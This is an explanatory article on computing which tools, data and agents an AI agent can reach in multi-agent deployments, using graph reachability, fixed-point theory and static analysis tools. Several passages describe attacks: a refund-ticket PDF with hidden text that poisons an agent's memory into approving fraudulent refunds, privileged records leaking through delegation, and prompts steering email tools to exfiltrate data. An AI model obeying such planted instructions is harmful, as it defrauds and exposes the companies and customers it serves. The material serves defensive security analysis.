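# Computing which tools, permissions and data an AI agent can reach, and what the computation misses

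## What an agent can reach, directly and through others

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as tool calls, in a loop. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a ticket search or a database query. Companies often connect several agents so that one receives a request and passes parts of the work to others. An agent in such a system can cause effects that are not described in its own tool list, because another agent, or the account a tool uses, has access that the agent lacks.

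Reachability analysis is a way to list those effects before they happen. The analyst draws the deployment as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges), and follows the arrows to see where they lead. The technique is much older than AI agents; garbage collectors, for instance, use it to find which memory a running program can still access.

### How an agent acts on the world

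*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent acts. The model reads its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, and proposes an action. Software around the model carries out the action and appends the result to the context, and the model proposes the next one. Each proposal is only a structured message with the name of an operation, such as "send_email", and its parameters. An execution layer passes the message to a local function, a web interface, a cloud service or an MCP server. The order of calls depends on the context, which may include retrieved documents and other text that outsiders wrote, so no one fixes it in advance.

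MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard that agents use to find and call tools on separate servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's own machine or across a network. Anthropic introduced the standard in late 2024, and the project that maintains it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project's *Architecture overview* describes how agents find and call the tools. The application that runs the agent connects to each server and sends a "tools/list" request. The server replies with a list of its tools, giving each one's name, title for human readers, description, and input schema. The application merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and arguments.

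An entry for a database tool might consist of the name "run-query", the description "Run a query against the support database" and one text field for the query. That is enough to call the tool, but the entry doesn't show which account the server uses to log in to the database, or what else that account can open.

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain a new ability. Under the open standard that Agent Skills publishes, the agent reads only each skill's name and description at startup. When a task matches the description, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them, sometimes running code from the folder. Anthropic's *Skills overview* says that skills in its products require code execution. A skill can therefore widen what an agent does without adding to its tool list, because the skill's scripts run through the agent's existing ability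 to execute code, with access to whatever files and credentials the execution environment holds.

Agents can also delegate, which means passing a task, and sometimes permissions, to another agent. In a handoff, one form of delegation, the second agent takes over the conversation. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the documentation for its agent development kit, gives a customer-support example in which a triage agent can hand off to a billing agent or a refund agent. Each handoff appears to the model as a tool, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent", and by default the refund agent receives the entire conversation so far. A developer can instead wrap the specialist as an ordinary tool. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* explains that the first agent then stays in charge and uses the specialist's answer in its own reply. In both designs, the specialist appears as a single entry in the first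 agent's tool list, and the specialist's own tools do not appear there.

Finally, an agent's reach depends on the account its tool uses. A service account is an account that an application, rather than a person, uses to log in. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* says that an application that authenticates as a service account can access everything the account can. The operator usually attaches the account to the machine that runs the application, and any application on that machine can then log in as it. So if an administrator gave the account rights to two tables, a query tool written for one of them can reach both. Many agents do not have a service account of their own. *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the common practice of running an agent on a person's computer under that person's account, which gives the agent the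 user's broad access and lets it impersonate the user.

### Direct and indirect access

An agent has direct access to the tools on its own list. It has indirect access to anything else it can reach through a tool's account or another agent's tools.

*EAIR* (2026), a study of interaction risks among agents in companies, includes a test world that isolates the difference between what an agent can reach directly and what it can reach through another agent. An employee assistant can look people up in a public directory but has no other access to their records. A specialist agent has a privileged read that returns a person's full record. A low-privilege requester, entitled only to the public fields, sends an ordinary planning request that never asks for private data. The assistant cannot open the full record, so it has to delegate to the specialist. The specialist runs inside the assistant's tool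 call, and its free-text answer comes back as the result of that call, which the assistant can then relay to the requester. The researchers built nine versions of the task across human resources, finance and security, and planted unique marker strings in four fields of each record. An auditor who read only the assistant's tool list would find a directory lookup and a way to ask another agent, but would miss the full record that the assistant can reach through the specialist.

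The system that receives a tool call often cannot detect access that the tool list hides. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes one such case, the transitive delegation problem. An orchestrating agent summarizes the user's task and gives a second agent a partial description. The second agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the runtime but not the user. The call succeeds because the credential is genuine, but nothing ties it to what the user originally authorized. According to the paper, the problem is that agents often delegate without narrowing the authority they pass on, not that delegation is unsafe in itself. An agent asked only to summarize a text, for example, should not inherit permission to write.

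### Permitted calls that add up to something else

Indirect access matters even when every step is permitted. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines semantic privilege escalation as a sequence of tool calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ in which the agent's authorization covers the effect of each call, but the combined effect exceeds the authorization's intended scope. Unlike classical privilege escalation, it does not exploit a software flaw. An access-control system that evaluates one call at a time will allow all n calls.

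In Muruaga's example, an agent is allowed to read confidential documents and send external email. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent send confidential documents outside the company.

A longer hypothetical scenario in Chu's survey spreads the steps over time and across agents. A customer sends a support agent a refund ticket with a PDF attached. The PDF contains an instruction, in microscopic text, to remember to silently approve this user's future refund requests above $500. The agent saves a summary that includes the instruction to its long-term memory and answers the ticket normally. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, the agent retrieves the memory and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. When the support agent escalates to a billing agent, it also passes along the contaminated summary as trusted context. A reviewer who examined either agent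 alone would see only routine tickets and refunds.

A graph alone cannot show whether a sequence of calls is an escalation in this sense, because the definition depends on what somebody intended and the graph does not record intentions. It can show which calls are available to combine. Muruaga argues that this is the more dependable thing to control, because an attacker can induce an agent with an external communication tool to leak documents, but an agent without one cannot leak them that way, whatever text the attacker slips into its context. That is right, but in a deployment with several agents, indirect access counts too. An agent that cannot send email could still leak documents by handing off to an agent that can.

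### An example deployment

Suppose a company runs customer support with an intake agent and an operations agent. The intake agent reads incoming requests. It can call a ticket-search tool and hand the conversation to the operations agent, which can hand it back. The operations agent can call send-email and run-query. Run-query logs in with a service account that can read a customer database and a payroll table. Perhaps someone set up the account for a finance report and reused it.

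The company also has an archive agent and a cleanup agent left over from a data-retention project. They hand off only to each other, and nothing else in the deployment calls either one. The cleanup agent can call a delete-records tool.

As a graph, this has eleven nodes and eleven edges. The nodes are four agents, four tools, the service account and the two data stores.

| From | Edges to |
|---|---|
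| intake agent | ticket-search, operations agent |
| operations agent | intake agent, send-email, run-query |
| run-query | service account |
| service account | customer database, payroll table |
| archive agent | cleanup agent |
| cleanup agent | archive agent, delete-records |

The five nodes that never appear on the left have no outgoing edges. A fuller drawing would add edges from some of them, from ticket-search to the stored tickets and from send-email to the mail system and its recipients.

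In the graph, the handoff from operations back to intake has its own arrow because permission to hand off in one direction does not imply permission in the other. The service account is a node, rather than a property of run-query, because accounts have arrows going both in and out. Google Cloud describes a service account both as a principal, to which an administrator grants access, and as a resource, to which other people and programs can receive access. Anyone who obtains the right to impersonate the account gets everything the account can open, and the graph shows this right as another arrow into the account's node.

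The arrows follow calls and logins, and data may move in the other direction. When run-query reads the payroll table, the arrows point towards the table and the salaries come back. After a handoff, the intake agent may never see the results, because the operations agent now owns the conversation. Saying that the intake agent can reach a resource therefore means that a chain of calls starting from it can end at that resource, not necessarily that the intake agent gets to read the contents.

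### What an edge claims, and what a missing edge claims

An edge records that one part of the deployment can call, use or pass something to another, however unlikely that is. The edges leading from the operations agent to payroll stay in the graph even if the agent goes a year without querying it. In the *EAIR* test world, the specialist can refuse to disclose a record, and a well-behaved one will, but disclosure remains possible because the model chooses in each run and may respond differently if the request is reworded. NIST similarly notes that agents with broad instructions and broad access may use tools or data that nobody expected them to use. An estimate of how likely each call is would be useful for other purposes, but it would be a poor basis for a security boundary when an attacker can write part of the context.

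Missing edges are harder to interpret, because the table above is only a description that someone compiled. A missing row may mean that no connection exists or that no one looked for one, and it doesn't block any call. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) also models an agent system as a directed graph, in which an edge means that one source has permission to access or influence another. In that case, the system enforces the graph as its access rule. User A has an edge to A's calendar and none to B's, so A can't open B's calendar.

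People usually read such a record under the closed-world assumption, which treats anything unrecorded as absent, so a missing edge counts as no edge. The classic statement is Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). For example, an airline's database lists its flights and the cities they connect. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them. Under the open-world assumption, an unlisted fact is unknown. Reiter shows that the two assumptions can give different answers to the same question, using a table of four teachers and their students in which only teachers a and b have an entry for student B. If we ask who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is the other two teachers, c and d, while the open-world answer is nobody, because the table has no record that c and d do not teach B.

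Leaving negative facts unstated saves a lot of writing, because they usually far outnumber positive ones. The example's eleven nodes make 110 ordered pairs of distinct nodes, and it records 11 of these as edges, so no one has to write out the other 99 as denials. But Reiter noted that the practice "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", and an airline has better grounds for presuming this about its flights than a company has about its agents. The sentence "nothing else in the deployment calls either agent" is a closed-world sentence. If a forgotten nightly job starts the archive agent, the sentence is false, but the table is unchanged.

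A single undiscovered connection can overturn a finding that no path exists, because that finding depends on edges being absent. A path already found through recorded edges remains a path however many more edges are discovered.

### Two questions

A reviewer can use the graph to find an agent's reachable set, which is everything the agent leads to when edges are followed forwards. Someone about to expose the intake agent to the public can use this set to find the worst that a hostile ticket could set in motion.

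The owner of the payroll table has the opposite concern and wants to know who can reach it. The answer is the table's co-reachable set, which contains everything with a path to the table and can be found by following edges backwards from it. No tool list answers this question even in part, because each list covers one agent and the owner may not know which agents exist.

For a fixed graph, both sets can be determined exactly. Each is the smallest set that a simple function returns unchanged. These results apply to the graph as drawn, which can become out of date when agents add tools or start helpers while running.

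## Computing the reachable set, forwards and backwards

The function behind the reachable set follows every arrow by one step. Let A be the set of nodes where the analysis starts, which here contains only the intake agent. For any set of nodes X, define

F(X) = A ∪ {v : some u in X has an edge to v}

where ∪ joins two sets. F returns the start nodes plus every node at the far end of an arrow from X. It doesn't automatically keep the members of X. Given only the cleanup agent, for example, it returns the intake agent, the archive agent and delete-records, and drops the cleanup agent itself.

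An analyst finds everything the intake agent can reach by applying F to the empty set, then to each successive result, until the result stops changing.

| Application of F | Nodes that appear for the first time | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | intake agent | 1 |
| 2 | ticket-search, operations agent | 3 |
| 3 | send-email, run-query | 5 |
| 4 | service account | 6 |
| 5 | customer database, payroll table | 8 |
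| 6 | none | 8 |

The sixth application returns the set it received. A set with this property, F(X) = X, is a fixed point of F.

A path connects the intake agent to each of these eight nodes and to no others. The first application returns just the start nodes, and each further application extends the paths by one edge, so after i applications the set contains exactly the nodes at most i − 1 edges from the start. The payroll table first appears at the fifth application, so it is four edges away.

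### Why the iteration stops at the right set

F is monotone, meaning that adding nodes to its input never removes nodes from its output. In symbols, if X ⊆ Y (every member of X is also in Y), then F(X) ⊆ F(Y). Let v be any node in F(X). Either v is a start node, in which case it is also in F(Y), or some u in X has an edge to v. Since u is also in Y, v is in F(Y). The proof works because the definition of F never leaves a node out because X contains a particular node.

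Two classical theorems apply to monotone functions. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that every monotone function on a complete lattice has a least fixed point and a greatest fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The subsets of a graph's nodes form a complete lattice, with unions and intersections as the bounds. Tarski and Bronisław Knaster had already proved in 1927 that a monotone function on subsets has a fixed point, so the result is known as the Knaster–Tarski theorem.

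For sets, the proof is short. Call a set X closed if F(X) ⊆ X, meaning X contains the start nodes and no edge leads out of it. The set of all nodes is closed, so at least one closed set exists. Let L be the intersection of all closed sets.

1. L lies inside every closed set X, so monotonicity gives F(L) ⊆ F(X) ⊆ X. This holds for every closed X, so F(L) ⊆ L, and L is itself closed.
2. Applying F to both sides of F(L) ⊆ L gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is closed too. L lies inside every closed set, so L ⊆ F(L).
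3. The two inclusions together give F(L) = L. Every fixed point is a closed set, so every fixed point contains L, and L is the least.

A reviewer can use closed sets without computing L. Any set that contains the intake agent and has no edges leading out of it is an upper limit on what the agent can reach.

The theorem shows that a least fixed point exists but gives no practical way to find it, since a graph with n nodes has 2ⁿ subsets to intersect. Kleene's theorem supplies the method. In the version that Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, prove for lattices of finite height, repeated application from the bottom element ends at the least fixed point. For sets of nodes, the bottom element is the empty set, ∅. Certainly ∅ ⊆ F(∅), and applying F to both sides again and again gives a chain in which each set contains the one before it:

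∅ ⊆ F(∅) ⊆ F(F(∅)) ⊆ …

With n nodes, the chain can grow at most n times before it reaches a fixed point. If Z is any fixed point, then ∅ ⊆ Z, so F(∅) ⊆ F(Z) = Z. Repeating this step shows that every later set in the chain is also contained in Z, so the chain ends at the smallest fixed point.

The general form of Kleene's theorem requires continuity, a stronger property than monotonicity (Platzer, lecture notes *Monotone Frameworks*). Every monotone function on a finite lattice is continuous, so monotonicity is enough when the graph is finite. For infinite lattices, *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979) proves Tarski's result by continuing the iteration beyond any finite number of steps, which no computer can do. This is one reason it matters whether a deployment has a fixed, finite list of nodes.

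F is also what Møller and Schwartzbach call distributive: F(X ∪ Y) = F(X) ∪ F(Y). Two agents together therefore reach exactly the union of what each reaches alone, so a reviewer can analyse them separately and merge the results. Rules with several preconditions, such as an action that needs both a key and an approval, are still monotone but not distributive, so the merged results can miss things the agents reach only together.

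### A second fixed point, and why it is wrong

Adding the archive agent, the cleanup agent and delete-records to the example's eight-node set gives another fixed point. Applying F to these eleven nodes keeps the two added agents because each has an edge to the other, and keeps delete-records because the cleanup agent can call it.

No path leads from the intake agent to any of those three. The two leftover agents are in the larger set only because each leads to the other. The least fixed point avoids such circular support because the iteration starts with the empty set and adds a node only when a node already in the set leads to it.

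This problem is well known in garbage collection. *A Unified Theory of Garbage Collection* (Bacon, Cheng and Rajan, 2004) describes the two main ways to reclaim memory as two solutions of the same fixed-point equation. A tracing collector starts from the program's roots, which are the variables it is using, and follows references forwards. A reference-counting collector counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count falls to zero. In the paper's smallest example, there are no roots and two objects refer only to each other. The equation holds whether both counts are zero or both are one. Tracing finds the least fixed point and frees the pair, while simple reference counting finds the greatest and never frees them. The difference between the two solutions is called cyclic garbage.

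A company makes the reference-counting mistake if its rule for retiring agents is "remove any agent that nothing calls". That rule would never remove the archive and cleanup agents, since each has a caller. A trace from the agents that people use would identify both for removal, because it would not reach them.

For a security question, the larger set errs on the side of caution, because it contains everything the intake agent can reach, plus some things it can't. But a reviewer relying on it would investigate how a customer's ticket could delete records, even though the graph contains no such route.

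### The worklist algorithm

Applying F repeatedly is wasteful because each round re-examines every edge that earlier rounds examined. In the example, the six applications examine 29 edges in total, although only eight edges leave the reachable nodes. A worklist algorithm examines each of those eight edges once, by keeping a set of nodes found so far and a list of nodes whose edges it has yet to follow.

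1. Put every start node in the found set and on the worklist.
2. Take a node u off the worklist.
3. For each edge from u to a node v that is not yet in the found set, add v to the found set and the worklist, and record u as v's predecessor.
4. Go back to step 2 until the worklist is empty.

When the algorithm stops, it has followed every edge from every node in the found set, so no edge leads out of the set. The set also contains the start nodes, so it is closed and must include the whole least fixed point. It contains nothing else, because the algorithm adds only nodes reachable from a start node. The algorithm therefore produces the same set as iterating F.

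Each node enters the worklist at most once, and the algorithm looks at each edge at most once, so the running time is O(nodes + edges), which grows at most in proportion to the size of the graph. A deployment with 10,000 nodes and 100,000 edges needs around 110,000 elementary steps, which an ordinary computer completes in a fraction of a second. Reachability is an especially fast case of a more general method. Møller and Schwartzbach give the general running time of a simple worklist as O(n · h · k), where n is the number of nodes, h is how many times the value at one node can change, and k is the time needed to recompute it, provided that each node directly affects only a bounded number of others. In a reachability analysis, the value at a node can change only once, from "not found" to "found", so h is 1.

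The predecessors recorded in step 3 provide evidence for each result. For example, tracing them back from the payroll table shows how the intake agent can reach it. The path runs from the intake agent to the operations agent through a permitted handoff, then to run-query through a tool registration, to the service account through a login setting, and to the payroll table through a database grant. Someone who doubts the finding can check each of these four edges separately. If the worklist is a queue, which releases nodes in the order they arrived, the recorded path also has the fewest possible edges.

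The algorithm records only one path per node, even when there are several. If the company also let the intake agent call run-query directly, the queue version would record that shorter route, and removing the direct call would still leave payroll reachable through the operations agent. After any repair, the analyst has to run the computation again to check for remaining paths.

### Working backwards from the payroll table

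The owner of the payroll table can use the same method with the arrows reversed. Define

B(Y) = {payroll table} ∪ {u : u has an edge to some v in Y}

B is monotone for the same reason as F, and its least fixed point is the co-reachable set of the payroll table. Applying B repeatedly, starting from the empty set, adds one node at a time: the payroll table, then the service account, run-query, the operations agent and the intake agent. The sixth application adds nothing, because only the operations agent has an edge to the intake agent, and it is already in the set.

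The set has five nodes, including the table itself, and two of them are agents. Neither agent has payroll on its tool list. The customer database is not in the set, even though the same account gives access to it, because no edge leads from that database to payroll.

One backward pass takes no more computation than one forward pass. The owner could instead run a forward pass from every agent and note which results include payroll, but that takes as many passes as there are agents and requires a complete list of them. The backward search finds the relevant agents without such a list, provided that their edges are in the graph. It can also start from several resources at once, such as every table with personal data, and report everything that leads to any of them. If the algorithm records the next node on the way to payroll instead of a predecessor, the owner can trace a path from each agent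 in the result to the table.

### Nodes on a route between the two

Someone who wants to cut the intake agent off from the payroll table needs to know which nodes lie between them. A node is on some route from the agent to the table exactly when the agent can reach it and it can reach the table, so these nodes are the intersection of the agent's forward set and the table's backward set.

In the example, the intersection consists of the intake agent, the operations agent, run-query, the service account and the payroll table. It leaves out ticket-search, send-email and the customer database, which are in the forward set but don't lead to payroll. It includes everything in the backward set. If a separate finance script also logged in with the service account, the intersection would leave that script out, because it wouldn't be on any route from the intake agent. The payroll table's owner would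 still want to know about the script, since it could reach the table.

Routes here may visit a node more than once. The intake agent is on a route from the operations agent to payroll, because operations can hand a conversation to intake, receive it back, and then run the query. The context may have changed by the time the conversation returns.

The intersection shows which nodes are on at least one route, but not which nodes every route needs. A node is essential if the forward search can't reach the target after the node is deleted. Deleting run-query stops the intake agent from reaching payroll. Deleting the service account would too, but it would also break the finance script. Narrowing the account's rights so that it can't read payroll would remove only the last edge.

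### Loops and strongly connected components

The handoffs between the intake and operations agents form a loop. The intersection of a node's forward set (everything it can reach) and its backward set (everything that can reach it) is the node's strongly connected component, the largest group containing it in which every member can reach every other. The intake agent's forward set has eight nodes, but its backward set has only the intake and operations agents, so those two form its component. The archive and cleanup agents form another component, and each of the remaining seven nodes is a component by itself.

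All members of a component have the same reachable set, because anything one member can reach, the others can reach through it. They also share the same co-reachable set. In the example, the company gave ticket-search to the intake agent and the email and database tools to the operations agent, but both agents reach the same eight nodes. A tool given to either agent is within reach of both. If the company removed the permission to hand conversations back, the operations agent's reachable set would shrink to six nodes, losing the intake agent and ticket-search, but the intake agent's would stay at eight. The forward handoff, from the intake agent to the operations agent, would still expose payroll to customers' tickets.

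An analyst can also treat each component as a single node. The collapsed graph has no loops, so one pass in reverse topological order can compute each component's reachable set from those of later components. Standard algorithms find all the components in O(nodes + edges) time.

Such loops occur in real agent software, and some have no reliable way to stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 6,549 public repositories of Python agent applications for "infinite agentic loops", in which a program can keep repeating model calls, tool calls or handoffs between agents without an effective limit. The paper's tool, IAL-Scan, turns each project into a graph of loops, calls, tool use and handoffs, and finds the strongly connected components that have more than one node or an edge from a node to itself. It keeps a component only if an agent's entry point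 can reach it and the repeated path can reach an expensive operation or something that grows with each round, such as the message history. It then checks whether a limit on turns, retries or time covers the whole loop.

The search produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model filtered these down to 74, and manual review confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. Fourteen of the failures, in 13 projects, are multi-agent chats with no turn limit, and these are the most like the handoff loop in the example. Others involve a single agent. In an NVIDIA customer-service assistant, the program calls the model again whenever its answer is empty or malformed, and adds a corrective message to the history each time, with no limit on attempts.

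The 68 loops are only those without a reliable limit, since IAL-Scan discards the rest. Ordinary loops must be far more common, because every agent runs in one. Unbounded loops appeared in fewer than 1% of the projects. This is probably an undercount, because the researchers confirmed seven more failures when they reviewed alerts from two other methods, and IAL-Scan models only eight agent frameworks. They identified these failures by reading code, so the study shows that the programs could run without stopping, but not how often they have done so.

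The worklist algorithm finishes even when handoffs form a loop, because it adds each node only once. When it follows the handoff from operations back to intake, it finds that intake is already in the set and moves on. A limit on turns saves money but does little to reduce access. The intake agent can reach the payroll table with one handoff and one tool call, so a limit of ten turns leaves the table reachable.

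### Proving that a node cannot reach payroll

The six nodes outside payroll's co-reachable set are the ones that cannot reach it. They are also a fixed point, but of a different function and from the other end of the lattice. Define

G(Z) = {u : u is not the payroll table, and every edge from u leads into Z}

A node with no outgoing edges satisfies the second condition automatically. A node is in G(Z) exactly when it is not in B applied to the complement of Z. Taking complements turns smaller sets into larger ones, so the complement of B's least fixed point is G's greatest fixed point.

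The computation starts with all eleven nodes and applies G repeatedly. The first application removes the payroll table. The second removes the service account, because one of its edges now leads outside the set, and the next three remove run-query, the operations agent and the intake agent, one at a time. Applying G again leaves the remaining six nodes unchanged. They are ticket-search, send-email, the customer database, the archive agent, the cleanup agent and delete-records.

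Here the greatest fixed point is the right one, as the two unused agents show. If the analyst started from the empty set instead, the first application of G would return the four nodes other than payroll that have no outgoing edges, and the process would stop there. It would never clear the archive agent or the cleanup agent, because each could be cleared only after the other. Using each agent's inclusion to justify the other's was a mistake when computing what the intake agent could reach. It is sound for showing that the two agents cannot reach payroll, because the only edge out of the pair goes to delete-records, where the chain of calls ends.

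"Cannot reach payroll" is therefore an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true after every step. If a chain of calls is at one of the six nodes, every later node in the chain is also one of the six, however long the chain becomes.

Tarski also shows that the greatest fixed point of G is the union of all sets Z for which Z ⊆ G(Z). So to prove that a node cannot reach payroll, it is enough to find one such set that contains the node. For the archive agent, the set containing the archive agent, the cleanup agent and delete-records works. Payroll is not in the set, and all three edges from its members end inside the set. A reviewer can check this without looking at the other eight nodes.

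### What a new edge can change

A path and a closed set can both serve as proof, but discovering edges that were missing from the graph affects them differently. Suppose the old edges E are part of a larger collection E′, and write F and F′ for the functions built from E and E′ with the same start nodes. Then the old reachable set is part of the new one. Every old edge is still available, so F(X) ⊆ F′(X) for every set X. Both iterations start from the empty set, and if the i-th set for E lies inside the i-th set for E′, monotonicity and this inclusion ensure that the next one does too. The old set therefore lies inside the new one at every stage, including the last.

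So adding even one edge can overturn an "unreachable" verdict, but adding edges never overturns a "reachable" one. In the example, the intake agent cannot reach delete-records. If the operations agent turns out to be able to start the archive agent as well, the path to payroll stays the same, but the intake agent's reachable set grows from eight nodes to eleven, and a hostile ticket could trigger a deletion.

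The verdict that the intake agent can reach payroll depends on four edges being real, while the verdict that it cannot reach delete-records depends on 24 edges being absent, one from each of the eight reachable nodes to each of the three others. Any one of those 24 edges would overturn the second verdict, because each of the three other nodes either is delete-records or leads to it. The other 75 of the graph's 99 absent edges don't affect this verdict, since adding all of them would still create no path out of the eight-node set. An auditor can therefore check a list of 24 absences, but the list covers only known nodes, so a forgotten script that connects the two groups would not be on it.

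An exercise in Møller and Schwartzbach's textbook states the same asymmetry in general terms. The set difference X \ Y (the members of X that are not in Y) is monotone in X but not in Y. The unreachable nodes are all the nodes minus the reachable ones, so the unreachable set shrinks when the reachable set grows.

If the graph contains an edge that doesn't exist in the real system, a "reachable" verdict may be false, but an "unreachable" verdict is still safe, because removing an edge can never create a path. An analyst who mainly wants to rely on "unreachable" verdicts should therefore include doubtful edges and accept some false alarms. The resulting graph is called an over-approximation because it includes everything possible in the real system and perhaps some things that aren't.

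The asymmetry also affects who can answer when several teams each know part of the graph. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) describes two problems in which several machines each hold some of the edges. In deadlock detection, the machines look for a cycle of transactions that are all waiting for one another. Once two machines have combined their edges into a cycle, nothing a third machine reports can undo it. In garbage collection, the machines look for objects that no path from the root can reach. A machine that sees no path to an object cannot safely delete it, because the missing edges may be on other machines. The machines must first coordinate to make sure that it has heard "everything there is to hear".

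Their paper generalizes this as the CALM theorem (Consistency As Logical Monotonicity). A program has a consistent distributed implementation that needs no coordination if and only if it is monotone, meaning that more input never removes any of its output. Ameloot and colleagues proved the theorem formally in terms of databases. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) gives a more general proof in terms of distributed computation, and also uses garbage collection as an example of a problem that fails the condition.

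In a company, the platform team may know the handoffs, and the database team may know the account's rights. Once the two teams combine the four edges on the path, they can report that the intake agent reaches payroll, without input from other teams. But nobody can report that the agent cannot reach delete-records until every team has supplied its edges and confirmed that its list is complete.

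## Recovering the graph from code and configuration

The computations so far take the graph's edges as given. A person can write down eleven edges by hand, but a company with hundreds of agents needs a program to extract them. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, is an obvious place to start because it already produces a similar graph for ordinary software, known as a call graph. Each node in a call graph is a function, and an edge means that one function can call another.

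An extracted graph can include false edges or miss real ones. *PyCG* (2021), which presents a call-graph builder for Python, calls a graph complete if it has no false edges and sound if it has every edge that occurs when the program runs. Concluding that an agent cannot reach payroll depends on soundness, because a missing edge could be part of a path to it.

### Why a call graph misses agents' edges

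*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a short program in the style of OpenAI's agent development kit. ResearchAgent can search the web, and OpsAgent can send email through a tool on a remote MCP server. The program's last statement runs ResearchAgent on a user's request to look for recent updates and notify someone by email.

No line of the program calls the search function, OpsAgent or the email tool. The developer only declares them, and the framework makes the calls later, when the model chooses them. The connections come from these declarations:

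- A decorator, which is a marker above a function's definition, registers the search function as a tool.
- Each agent's constructor, the call that creates the agent, takes a list of tools.
- ResearchAgent's constructor also takes a list of handoffs, which contains OpsAgent.
- The run uses a session object that stores the conversation, so information that one agent writes there can later reach the other.

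In a call graph, a constructor is an ordinary function that receives lists, so the graph has no edge from ResearchAgent to OpsAgent. A search over the graph would find no way for ResearchAgent to cause an email to be sent, even though one exists.

Each framework declares connections in its own way. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. In LangGraph, the developer adds nodes and edges explicitly. In CrewAI, the developer lists tasks, and the edges depend on whether the "process" setting is sequential or hierarchical. Changing that one word can rewire the whole graph without changing any function call in the developer's code. In AutoGen, the order of the agents in a group chat determines who speaks after whom, and in Google's kit, the developer nests agents inside one another.

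Python call graphs have gaps even for ordinary function calls. PyCG finds about 70% of the edges in call graphs that people built by hand. *DyPyBench* (2024) compares PyCG's graphs with the calls that 39 real projects made while running their tests, and finds that the graphs contain only 49% of those edges. That figure probably exaggerates the problem for agents, since *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) attributes most of the missing edges to calls on Python's built-in types, which PyCG does not model.

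### How AgentFlow builds its graphs

AgentFlow, a tool by Wang and colleagues, reads an agent program's source code and turns the framework's declarations into edges. It first searches the code for constructs whose meaning the researchers defined in advance, a step called fact extraction. They modelled 143 constructs: 48 in OpenAI's kit, 31 in Semantic Kernel, 27 in LangChain and LangGraph, 22 in LlamaIndex and 15 in CrewAI. One construct can create several edges. For example, a LangGraph command that updates shared data and names the next node affects both data flow and execution order.

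The next step, alias resolution, connects each use of a name to the object it refers to. OpsAgent's tool list contains only the variable name "send_email", so AgentFlow traces the variable back to the statement that created it. That statement specifies a remote MCP tool, the server's address and a setting that requires approval for every call.

AgentFlow records what it finds as short facts, such as "Transfer ResearchAgent OpsAgent" and "Call OpsAgent SendEmail". It builds three graphs from these facts. The graphs share one set of nodes, which represent agents, prompts, models, tools and other capabilities, memory stores, and control policies such as approvals.

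- The component graph connects each agent to its prompt, model, tools and memory, and each policy to whatever it protects. Its edges have no direction.
- The control-flow graph has an edge from an agent to every tool or agent to which execution can pass. If a policy protects the transfer, the path runs through the policy's node.
- The data-flow graph shows where information can go: from prompts to agents, from agents to tools and back, from one agent to another, and in and out of memory.

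The control-flow graph matches the arrows in the customer-support example. A search over the component graph would give wrong answers, because two agents that share a memory store are connected there even if neither can call the other. The control-flow graph can also contain false routes. Suppose one approval policy protects a different tool for each of two agents. Edges lead from both agents to the policy's node and from there to both tools, so each agent appears able to reach the other's tool. This error can't cause a false "unreachable" verdict, because it only adds routes.

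If the company had written its customer-support deployment in one of the five frameworks, AgentFlow could in principle recover eight of the eleven edges. It would miss the edge from run-query to the service account and the two from the account to the data stores, because its control-flow edges start only at agents and policies. In the recovered graph, the route from the intake agent to payroll would therefore stop at run-query.

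### The prompt-to-tool query

Wang and colleagues use the graphs to look for prompts that can influence a sensitive action. Their query returns a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c whenever the following conditions all hold:

1. A path of data-flow edges leads from p to a.
2. A path of control-flow edges leads from a to c.
3. A data-flow edge leads directly from a to c, meaning that a supplies the tool's arguments.

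In the sample program, ResearchAgent's prompt can influence what it passes to OpsAgent, and OpsAgent supplies the email tool's arguments. The query therefore matches ResearchAgent's prompt with OpsAgent and the email tool. The approval requirement doesn't prevent the match, because the query also counts paths that pass through a policy's node.

The researchers ran the query on 5,399 public Python projects from GitHub. It flagged 238 of them (4.4%), with 4,357 separate findings. In 129 of the flagged projects, a prompt could influence a tool that sends data outside. The tools could access files in 74 projects, query a database in 42, and execute commands or code in 41. Some projects fall into more than one group.

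The share of flagged projects varies widely between frameworks:

| Framework | Projects | Flagged | Share | Data-flow constructs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | 3,823 | 133 | 3.5% | 3 |
| CrewAI | 947 | 10 | 1.1% | 4 |
| OpenAI's kit | 442 | 63 | 14.3% | 12 |
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 27 | 18.5% | 7 |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 5 | 12.2% | 6 |

The two frameworks with the lowest shares are also those for which AgentFlow models the fewest data-flow constructs. Their shares may be low because developers use them for less risky work or because AgentFlow misses more of the edges in those projects, and five frameworks are too few to tell which. Since AgentFlow may be missing edges, the overall 4.4% is a poor estimate of how common such risks are.

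Extraction takes much longer than the graph search that follows it. AgentFlow takes a median of 14 seconds per project, and more than 163 seconds for the slowest 5%. The worklist algorithm could search the largest graph AgentFlow produced, which has 3,370 nodes and 17,678 edges, in about 21,000 elementary steps.
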